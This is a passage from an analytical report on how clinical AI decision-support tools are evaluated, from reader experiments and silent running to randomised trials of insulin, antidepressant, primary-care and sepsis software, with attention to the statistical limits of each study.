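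| Judged effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgement, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average doctor left about 16 or 17 of the 60 patients untreated, which meant roughly eight fewer recoveries than if everyone had received it. Most of the missed recoveries were in the group labeled "less sensitive".

Each doctor saw noisy evidence. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. Even if the true recovery rates were identical, about one doctor in three would see a difference of at least 14 percentage points between the groups. But chance would favour each group equally often, so noise alone would not explain why the doctors' judgements favoured the "highly sensitive" group by 18.5 points on average.

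The doctors' belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. Their judgements were almost the same in both experiments, although the drug more than tripled the recovery rate in one and did nothing in the other. The figures for "highly sensitive" patients are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Many doctors may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated patients did. That mistake would have misled them even without an AI label.

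### Why the results differ

Sepsis doctors rejected most dangerous doses and may have improved on mediocre advice, while the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments were misled by a false label. The most likely reason is that the sepsis doctors could use their own knowledge. A specialist can see that a huge dose of vasopressor is wrong for a patient with high blood pressure. The disease in Vinas and colleagues' experiments was invented, so the doctors could discover the error only by tracking recoveries in four groups of patients, treated and untreated under each label.

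The doctors' beliefs about the software may also have mattered. In the Imperial simulation, the researchers told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the software on current patients. Vinas and colleagues told their participants nothing about testing, and they accept that doctors may reasonably have assumed the classification had been validated. Doctors in ordinary practice rely on protocols they have not checked themselves. The participants also differed between the studies. Vinas and colleagues used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they were doctors, many of them in general medicine.

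The timing of the advice is a less convincing explanation. The Imperial doctors committed to a dose before seeing the recommendation, which may have helped them resist it, but the doctors in the complex-case experiment did not have to commit to a decision first.

The contrast is also smaller than it appears. In the complex-case experiment, poor recommendations swayed clinicians about as strongly as good ones did. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, doctors only partly followed the label, and when the drug worked they still treated more than half of the patients labelled "less sensitive".

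No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. If prior knowledge matters most, doctors will catch bizarre advice more reliably than advice that is plausible but wrong. That is a serious limitation, because hidden confounding could easily produce plausible errors. For example, a recommender might wrongly learn that a drug does not help older patients, and its advice for any one patient would not look strange. Doctors on a ward would also have less chance of noticing the error than those in the experiment, who learned each patient's outcome at once.

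### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Researchers can measure influence without knowing the right treatment, but measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires someone to judge which advice was good. In the Imperial simulation, the researchers designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and independent specialists confirmed that they were. The 83% is therefore partly a result of the study's design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition may have inflated it. They also acknowledge that sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say whether doctors were wrong to stop 29% of the "safe" recommendations.

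Panels of experts can judge less extreme choices, but they often disagree. In the complex-case experiment, the five specialists' ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale for 28 of the 88 plans, and they had to resolve these differences by discussion. For some patients, the "optimal" plan scored only 5, meaning it was somewhat likely to help. As a group, unaided doctors chose an average of 7.7 different plans for each patient, so evidently many experienced doctors disagreed with the panel about which plan was best. The specialists at least gave their ratings without seeing the software's advice.

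Jacobs and colleagues also used a panel of five, and they scored clinicians lower for disagreeing with the panel's most common rating. When practising psychiatrists score below "fair" on such a test, they may have chosen poorly or not paid enough attention, or the panel's ratings may be wrong.

If software has found something the experts do not know, a panel may rate its advice poorly, just as a concordance rate would count it as a disagreement. The experiment would then record doctors who rejected that advice as having avoided a mistake. Vinas and colleagues avoided this problem only by inventing the disease, which meant that doctors could not judge the advice using their medical knowledge, as they normally would.

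## Silent running and first use at the bedside

In most experiments, doctors get all the information at once and see the advice while they are still deciding. On a working ward, the data may be incomplete and the advice may come too late. Developers can check for these problems through silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the software processes live patient data but the treating clinicians do not see its output. If that goes well, a few clinicians start to use the advice under supervision.

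### What live operation reveals

Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 10:00, the laboratory reports the lactate level at 10:50, and the nurse enters the morning's fluids at noon. The finished record may list the lactate under 10:00 and the fluids under the times the patient received them. Software tested on that record can use both for a recommendation at 10:00, but at the bedside it would not yet have either. Missing data of this kind can greatly change the advice, as Lu and colleagues found when they left out patients' earlier treatment.

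Medical practice also changes after developers collect their data, and the software can add to the change. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that once clinicians follow a new system's recommendations, patients may reach conditions that were rare in the records, where its advice is least reliable. Silent running cannot reveal this problem, because nobody acts on the advice.

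Advice can also arrive after the decision. Korom and colleagues report that the developers of AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, first considered running it when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the developers moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the notes. After launch, a surge of simultaneous requests slowed the responses, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even fast advice on the prescription came too late to be useful.

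Clinicians may stop looking at warnings if they come too often. In early tests of AI Consult, acknowledging one red warning triggered a check of the next, unfinished section of the notes, which could produce another red warning. The developers fixed this and made the criteria for red warnings less strict. Even so, the clinicians who had left the most warnings unresolved began leaving more of them unresolved again towards the end of the study.

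### Stages, measurements and reasons to stop

*The Evidence Ladder* has six steps: defining the decision, checking whether past data can inform it, estimating the policy's value, stress-testing that estimate, studying the system in live use, and monitoring it after launch. For live use, it recommends silent running, then limited use by clinicians, then controlled studies. It also recommends that researchers state the highest step they have reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation.

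*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for the small clinical studies that come before large trials. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones cover matters such as who will use the system and where it fits into care. Under the guideline, these studies should assess performance on a small scale, check safety, examine how people use the system and prepare for larger trials. The checklist leaves out measures of trust because there is no accepted way to measure it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. Experts consulted for the guideline disagreed about whether developers should modify a system during a study, since this can make the results hard to interpret.

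Neither document sets pass marks, so each hospital has to choose its own before it starts. The table lists suggested measures and stopping criteria.

| Stage | What to measure | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing data, delays, crashes, disagreements with clinicians, hazardous recommendations | Essential data often missing, advice too late to use, or hazards that a filter cannot block |
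| Review by clinicians not treating the patient | Their choice before and after seeing the advice, and their rating of it | Repeated unsafe advice, or reviewers who accept it |
| Supervised use | Adoption rate, reasons for rejection, treatment actually given, harm and near misses | Serious harm linked to the advice, or clinicians who approve it without checking |
| Wider use | The same measures by patient group and over time | A marked change in patients, data, advice or results |

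For the last stage, *The Evidence Ladder* recommends responding to a marked change with a review, a return to the earlier arrangement or a new study in live use.

Silent running has the same main problem as evaluation on past records. When the software disagrees with the doctor, the patient still gets the doctor's treatment, so nobody learns how the patient would have done on the treatment the software recommended.

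### Two AI Clinician studies without published results

Imperial College London planned two live studies of the AI Clinician. In the first, XP1, the software was to run in shadow mode at two NHS trusts, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. Researchers would compare the doses it recommended with the doses patients received, then show its advice to clinicians in a second stage. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022.

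The AI Clinician team expected a much smaller benefit than its published policy values had implied. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives an estimated 10% relative reduction in mortality. It still cites the original dose-match comparison, though useless advice can produce the same pattern.

Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial registry entries, lists a target of 15 participants for XP1. The planned measurements included delays, technical failures and the share of essential data available around the clock. Doctors evaluating the software in the background would state their own doses before and after seeing its advice, then rate the advice on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team could then calculate how much the advice changed each doctor's dose.

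XP2 was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. In XP1, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry *AI Clinician XP2*, the team had shown batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. Batches are enough to check the doses on current British patients, but testing whether doctors get the advice when they need it requires real-time use.

Syfrah (2023) gives the planned target for XP2 as 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Doctors would say whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended dose. The second question is close to the one in the Imperial simulation, so answers about real patients would help show whether the simulation's results hold on a ward. However, XP2 did not cover nurses, who make some of the dosing decisions. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis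 Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews at three London hospitals that experienced nurses adjust vasopressors within prescribed limits.

Neither study appears to have published results. XP1 was due to end in August 2024, but its registry entry dates from October 2023 and its status is unknown. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. Its entry has not changed since February 2023, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as not yet enrolling, so it may never have started. Studies stall for reasons such as money, staffing and trouble connecting to hospital records, so the lack of results does not show that the system failed. But eight years after the original paper, there seems to be no published evidence of how the AI Clinician performs on live patients.

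### Insulin advice for 16 patients

RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, did progress from work on past records to use with patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One model predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to insulin. A second learns which doses to recommend, partly by imitating doctors and partly by testing doses on the first model.

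The team began with simulated decisions about 40 past patients, for whom three specialists had agreed on reference doses. The software's doses differed from those by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for mid-level doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, blinded experts preferred the software's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons.

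Next, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside for 20 patients. They found about 70% acceptable at first. At a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%, clearly more than at the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust. That may be right, but clinicians can come to trust a system even if its advice is poor.

The final stage was a trial in 16 patients, who received doses based on the software's advice for up to five days. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Mean blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24.

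All 16 patients received the software's advice, so the trial cannot show how much of this fall the software caused. They were in hospital to get their glucose under control, they ate standard meals, and doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. People also tend to enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and it may then fall somewhat without any change in treatment.

The team's planning figures show how serious this problem is. To decide how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed that mean glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when clinicians optimised the insulin. They based this on published studies and earlier patients at the same hospital. With the software, glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L, the same drop they had expected from doctors working without it.

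The software would have added nothing if a comparison group had also improved by 2.5, lowered glucose by a further 1.0 if that group had improved by 1.5, and made control worse if it had improved by 3.5. A later randomized insulin trial provides such a comparison.

The small trial is still useful as a feasibility test. The software worked within the hospital's ordering system, and doctors accepted most of its doses. The improvement came without an obvious increase in low readings, as patients spent 1.2% of the time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L at the start and 1.3% at the end.

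### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

Clinicians may be less willing to use software's advice when a real patient's treatment depends on it. McIntosh and colleagues (2021) studied software that designs radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. A plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing nearby organs. Blinded reviewers compared the software's plan with one made by staff, first for past patients and then for men awaiting treatment.

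Reviewers judged 89% of the software's plans acceptable and chose them over the human plans in 72% of comparisons, according to *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*. The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* adds that the whole planning process took a median of 47 hours instead of 118. But physicians' selection of the software's plans fell by 21% when the choice determined a patient's actual treatment.

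The 72% combines both phases, so it overstates how often doctors would choose the software's plans in practice. If the phases were the same size and the rate fell by 21 percentage points, doctors chose the software's plan in a little over 80% of simulated cases and a little over 60% of real ones.

The review concludes that even blinded expert ratings may not predict acceptance once patient care is at risk. Doctors may have become more cautious because they were responsible for the result, or they may have known something about the patient that the plan did not reflect. Either explanation fits the figures. Acceptance also depends on individual taste. In the breast cancer study, two radiation oncologists often preferred the software's plans and two almost never did, so in a small department it could depend largely on who works there.

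### AI Consult and the effort to get clinicians to use it

The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda checked 100 randomly selected cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the warnings they would have seen. The study covered about 40,000 visits. The silent log showed how often problems went unresolved when clinicians saw no warning, so Penda could tell whether clinicians who did see warnings acted on them.

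In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians saw the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings, found most of them sound and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Clinicians who used the tool well coached their colleagues, managers praised clinics that did well, and each clinician with the tool learned how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

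Errors, as judged by independent physicians reading the notes, followed a similar pattern.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month (95% interval) | Main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The improvement between the two periods could be partly due to chance, since the intervals overlap. Engineers had also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, so the campaign may not be the only cause.

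The widely quoted reductions of 16% and 13% therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the campaign. Personal feedback and coaching can improve care on their own, and the comparison group did not receive scores on their unresolved warnings. A clinic that installed AI Consult alone might see results closer to those of the first month.

Some of the improvement may also reflect more complete notes rather than better care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and the largest reduction was in errors of history-taking and examination, which fell by 32%. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

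The colours of the warnings were informative. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and still 34% where it was green. Overall, the reported figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by the reviewers, fell from about 57% to 49%.

### What 100 or 500 reviewed cases can rule out

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software issues prescriptions itself. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot that allows Nolla Health's AI to prescribe topical acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly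 sample. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the company may not disclaim liability for physical harm, and the state does not endorse the product.

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients. If the software makes a serious error for a share p of patients, the chance of n patients in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

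(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate could still be as high as | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | Severe low blood sugar in the insulin trial |
| About 100 | 3% | Utah's first stage, and Penda's first safety check |
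| 500 | 0.6% | The end of case-by-case review in Utah |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

Software that made a serious error for one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in its first 100 patients, and a less than 1% chance of making none in its first 500. Penda's check of about 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but that result was compatible with unsafe advice in 3% of visits, or 12,000 of its 400,000 visits a year.

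The rule assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to about 3.7%. Reviewers who see the software's choice first may miss plausible mistakes. A physician who reviews a prescription the day it is written also cannot see a reaction that develops weeks later.

The limit also applies only to patients like those already reviewed. If 20 of the first 100 patients were pregnant, finding no errors among them would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 14% in pregnancy. A substantial software update would also weaken the evidence, because the earlier results would come from a different system.

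Weekly samples are better for catching large problems than small ones. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and a faulty update raises the rate of serious errors to 5%. The chance of missing the problem would be 36% after one week and about 5% after three. By then, many patients might have received a faulty prescription.

Relying on staff to report harm gives even weaker evidence. Penda's safety reports included no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm, in about 20,600 visits where clinicians could see it. Applying the rule of three to those visits would give an upper limit of about one case of harm in 7,000 visits, but nobody reviewed them all for harm. Staff can report only the harm they notice, and many patients never answered the follow-up call.

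The number of error-free cases needed depends on how much harm an error could cause. *The Evidence Ladder* argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the treatment's effects are. An error rate of up to 0.6%, which 500 error-free cases cannot rule out, may be tolerable for an acne cream that patients can stop using if their skin reacts. For vasopressors, that rate would mean a serious dosing error in about one patient in 170, and some of those patients could die before anyone corrected it.

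## Randomised trials

A randomised trial can directly test whether patients do better when their clinicians have a recommender's advice. Ratings, estimates from past records and experiments with written cases leave this question open. In a trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the advice, then compare what happens to the patients.

### What the lottery achieves

When a trial randomly chooses which patients' doctors see the system's advice, a doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment cannot influence which group a patient joins. Both groups will contain about the same share of frail patients, smokers and people who looked unwell, even if nobody recorded these traits. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the trial grows, and the confidence interval accounts for them.

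A trial could distinguish between the three situations that produced identical hospital records in the invented example of 1,000 patients. Suppose half of the patients have doctors who are advised to treat everyone and always do so, while the other half get usual care.

| What the drug does | Mortality with usual care | Mortality with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| Nothing | 25.5% | 25.5% |
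| Harms | 25.5% | 33% |

Nobody has to measure severity for this comparison to be fair.

Researchers have to compare the full randomised groups, including patients whose doctors ignored the system's advice (intention-to-treat analysis). Analysing only patients whose doctors followed the advice would reintroduce confounding, because doctors might follow it mainly for patients who were going to recover anyway. A trial therefore measures the effect of giving doctors access to the advice, whether or not they act on it.

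### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

A doctor who sees good advice about one patient may remember it when treating the next. If that doctor has patients in both groups, the comparison group benefits too, and the software looks less useful than it is. Many trials therefore use cluster randomisation, which randomly assigns clinicians, wards or clinics rather than individual patients.

The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. The design effect measures how much larger the trial has to be:

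design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial of AI Consult in Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was planned with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. This implies a ρ of only 0.006, yet 9,000 patients would still give only as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

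Randomising 103 clinicians instead of thousands of patients can also leave the groups less balanced by chance, which mattered in the Kenyan trial.

### Insulin doses and the non-inferiority margin

The 16-patient study of RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses in hospital, had no comparison group, but a trial of a similar system, iNCDSS, did. iNCDSS was trained on electronic health records and recommends doses for the next 24 hours. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested it for five days in 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. In one group, doctors reviewed the software's doses on their morning rounds and could change them. In the other, senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses themselves.

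The team wanted to know whether the software was about as good as the specialists, since that would make it useful on wards without any. An ordinary trial can't easily answer this, because it may find no significant difference only because it was too small. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss that large.

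The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). The margin was a loss of 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The software could therefore plausibly have reduced time in range by about 39 minutes a day, which is within the margin, or increased it by nearly two hours. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that the software was better.

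A wider margin makes it easier for a trial to succeed. Ying and colleagues set theirs at 6 points, half the standard deviation of time in range in earlier studies, but they give no clinical reason for accepting a loss of that size. The choice hardly matters here, because the trial would also have succeeded with a margin of 3 points.

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial did test the software's doses. If doctors had ignored the software and chosen doses themselves, the two groups would have received similar care, which would have pushed the difference towards zero and also made non-inferiority easier to show. The trial provides much less evidence about whether doctors would catch a bad dose, since they rejected only eight recommendations.

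No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. With 75 patients in the software group, the true rate of either could still be as high as 4%. The patients were on specialist wards, ate standard meals and had no severe infections or planned surgery, so the result may not apply to sicker patients elsewhere.

In an earlier six-month trial, ADVICE4U, Nimri, Battelino and colleagues studied 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps (*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*). Every three weeks, participants received new doses based on advice from either the DreaMed Advisor software or doctors at specialist centres. Time in range was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the doctors, according to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes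 insulin use for youths* (2020), and the software met the test for non-inferiority. Both groups were outside the target range about half the time, so many patients still had poor control even though the software matched the specialists.

The NextDREAM Consortium's press release, *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), overstates the result by calling the outcomes "equal", because non-inferiority only means that the software was not worse than the doctors by more than the trial's margin. The release also reports that HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell significantly with the software (by 0.32 points) but not with the doctors (0.19). This does not show that the software did better, because the confidence intervals for the two falls overlap heavily. The software group had no severe adverse events.

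### Choosing an antidepressant with the patient

PETRUSHKA, the Oxford tool that ranks antidepressants partly by the side effects each patient most wants to avoid, did better than usual care in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2026. The researchers randomised 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Within eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) with usual care (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88).

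The PETRUSHKA tool evidently changed what doctors prescribed. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the most common choices were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine with the tool, and sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine with usual care.

The tool's comparisons between drugs and all its figures on side effects come from randomised trials. Ostinelli and colleagues explain that the developers relied on trials for side effects because these were poorly reported in the English records used for other predictions. Side effects, symptom relief and the chance of stopping the drug each count for a third of a drug's score.

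The benefit probably came more from avoiding side effects than from predicting which drug would relieve symptoms best. If we take the difference between the groups at face value, 28 fewer patients stopped treatment, including 17 fewer who stopped because of side effects. Psychiatric Times reports no difference in symptoms at eight weeks. The model's symptom predictions were also imprecise, with an average error of about 4.6 points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

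Patients knew whether they had used the tool, and people who have just helped choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, says that finding out which part of the tool works would take a much larger trial with a different design. Such a trial could randomise the predictions and the questions about preferences separately. If the questions alone account for the benefit, a printed list of side effects might work nearly as well as the tool.

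Missing data are a further problem, especially for the later results. At 24 weeks, average depression scores were 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, but fewer than half the patients in each group (129 in each) reported a score. If patients doing badly on PETRUSHKA were less likely to report a score than those doing badly on usual care, the tool would look more effective than it was.

The main outcome was more complete, with data missing for 30 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 17 in the other. Some of these patients had turned out to be ineligible. If all 30 had stopped treatment and none of the 17 had, the stopping rate would have been 26% in both groups. Such a pattern is very unlikely, so the finding on stopping is much firmer than the finding on symptoms.

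Psychiatric Times also reports no significant benefit among patients whose doctor was a psychiatrist. Psychiatrists may need the tool less, as both the researchers and a *JAMA* editorial suggest, but the trial provides almost no evidence for this. Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients under psychiatrists, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 with usual care.

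### AI Consult in Kenya

Unlike the insulin and antidepressant tools, AI Consult comments on nearly everything a clinician does. In the trial at 16 Penda Health clinics, it used the language model GPT-4o, instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Half had AI Consult in their electronic records, and the rest used the same records without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

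The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a poor prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged the reported problems. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

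These raw figures slightly favour usual care, but the adjusted odds ratio, which accounts for clinic and clinician, favours AI Consult (0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The likely reason for the difference is an imbalance between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to usual care, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI Consult patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

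Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Whether the results rule out a benefit that large depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Estimated change per 1,000 patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals (rough calculation with a design effect of 1.5) | 2 more failures | 6 fewer to 9 more |
| Adjusted odds ratio, applied to the 2.0% rate | 5 fewer | 9 fewer to 2 more |
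| Agweyu and colleagues' adjusted difference in risk | 5 fewer | 13 fewer to 1 more |

The odds ratio just excludes a halving of failures, but the adjusted risk difference does not. All three estimates are compatible with a smaller benefit, such as 5 fewer failures per 1,000. The adjusted analyses also make a large increase in failures unlikely, though this conclusion depends on the adjustment.

Follow-up was good, but the trial lost track of 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few undetected ones could noticeably shift the result.

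Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records rated the care more highly with AI Consult, with the odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. However, clinicians could copy parts of the model's advice into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the wording of the notes. Treatment changed little on more specific measures. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it, and neither prescriptions for malaria nor treatment for high blood pressure differed clearly.

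Clinicians often did not follow the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings, the most serious kind, and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Penda had run a campaign to promote AI Consult in the earlier study, but this trial added no incentives or enforcement. It also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have recently used AI Consult and learned from it, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

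Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalised. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. The trial found no sign of serious harm but could easily have missed a rare one. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Feedback on sepsis care

Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested software that assesses treatment after it is given. When a patient with severe sepsis left one of two San Diego hospitals, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked the record against SEP-1, the official American list of required steps in sepsis care. Human experts reviewed every case and agreed with the software in 92%. The emergency doctor then received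 an email with congratulations or an explanation of what was missing, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the hospital's sepsis programme.

The trial randomised 66 doctors. Doctors in the comparison group received feedback only on cases the hospital had sampled for official reporting, and usually three or four months later. Care met the standard for 82.9% of 180 patients in the feedback group and 70.1% of 121 in the comparison group, an estimated improvement of 13.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 23.4). Clinical Trials Arena mistakenly describes these as percentages of doctors.

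Nearly all of the improvement came from one requirement, to give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Doctors failed to meet it for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the other group. But a doctor can also meet it by giving less fluid and recording a valid reason, such as heart failure. More patients in the feedback group received the full amount, but the difference was not statistically significant. The feedback may therefore have changed doctors' documentation more than their treatment.

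There was no significant difference in deaths within 30 days or in admissions to intensive care, but the trial was far too small to settle the question. If about 15% of patients died, as in the two large trials of fluid in sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend roughly 8 percentage points either way. There is also little reason to expect fewer deaths, because giving more fluid made no clear difference to survival in those two trials. Boussina and colleagues cite a review that found no good evidence that meeting SEP-1 saves lives.

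Hospitals still have a financial reason to want such software, because SEP-1 scores affect what Medicare pays them.

### Knowing which system a trial tested

A trial's result applies only to the version of the software that clinicians used. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials to cover AI systems. Agweyu and colleagues followed it. They name the release of GPT-4o they used, give its settings and have published the full instructions, so other researchers can see what the trial tested, although newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

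Many trials are less transparent. Ying and colleagues used the general checklist and described their training data only as electronic health records. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* notes that the algorithm in ADVICE4U was not fully disclosed. Boussina and colleagues kept improving their software during the trial, so the doctors' feedback covers more than one version.

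*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. The trial reports often left out where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm the trial used or how clinicians worked with it.

### Fast outcomes and narrow decisions

The insulin and antidepressant trials seem to suggest that recommenders succeed when the decision is narrow and the outcome is quick to measure. An insulin dose affects glucose within hours, and the next dose can correct an error. AI Consult, by contrast, covers hundreds of conditions, and most patients recover whatever the clinician does.

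Other trials of insulin advice make this explanation less convincing. Three compared an app that adapted its advice to the patient with an ordinary calculator for mealtime insulin doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven trials, including two of these, ABC4D and PEPPER. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports the third, which tested an app from McGill University.

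| App | Adults with type 1 diabetes | Main result, app versus ordinary calculator | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D | 37 | Change in daytime time in range: +0.1 versus +1.9 points (p = 0.53) | 79% |
| PEPPER | 54 | Time in range: 62.5% versus 58.4% (p = 0.27) | 87% |
| McGill | 84 | HbA1c lower by 0.40 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75) | 92% |

All three apps advised on a narrow decision whose outcome could be seen quickly, but only one produced a clear benefit. Kobayati and colleagues mention a fourth app, InControl Advice, which also failed to improve glucose control in a trial of 80 people.

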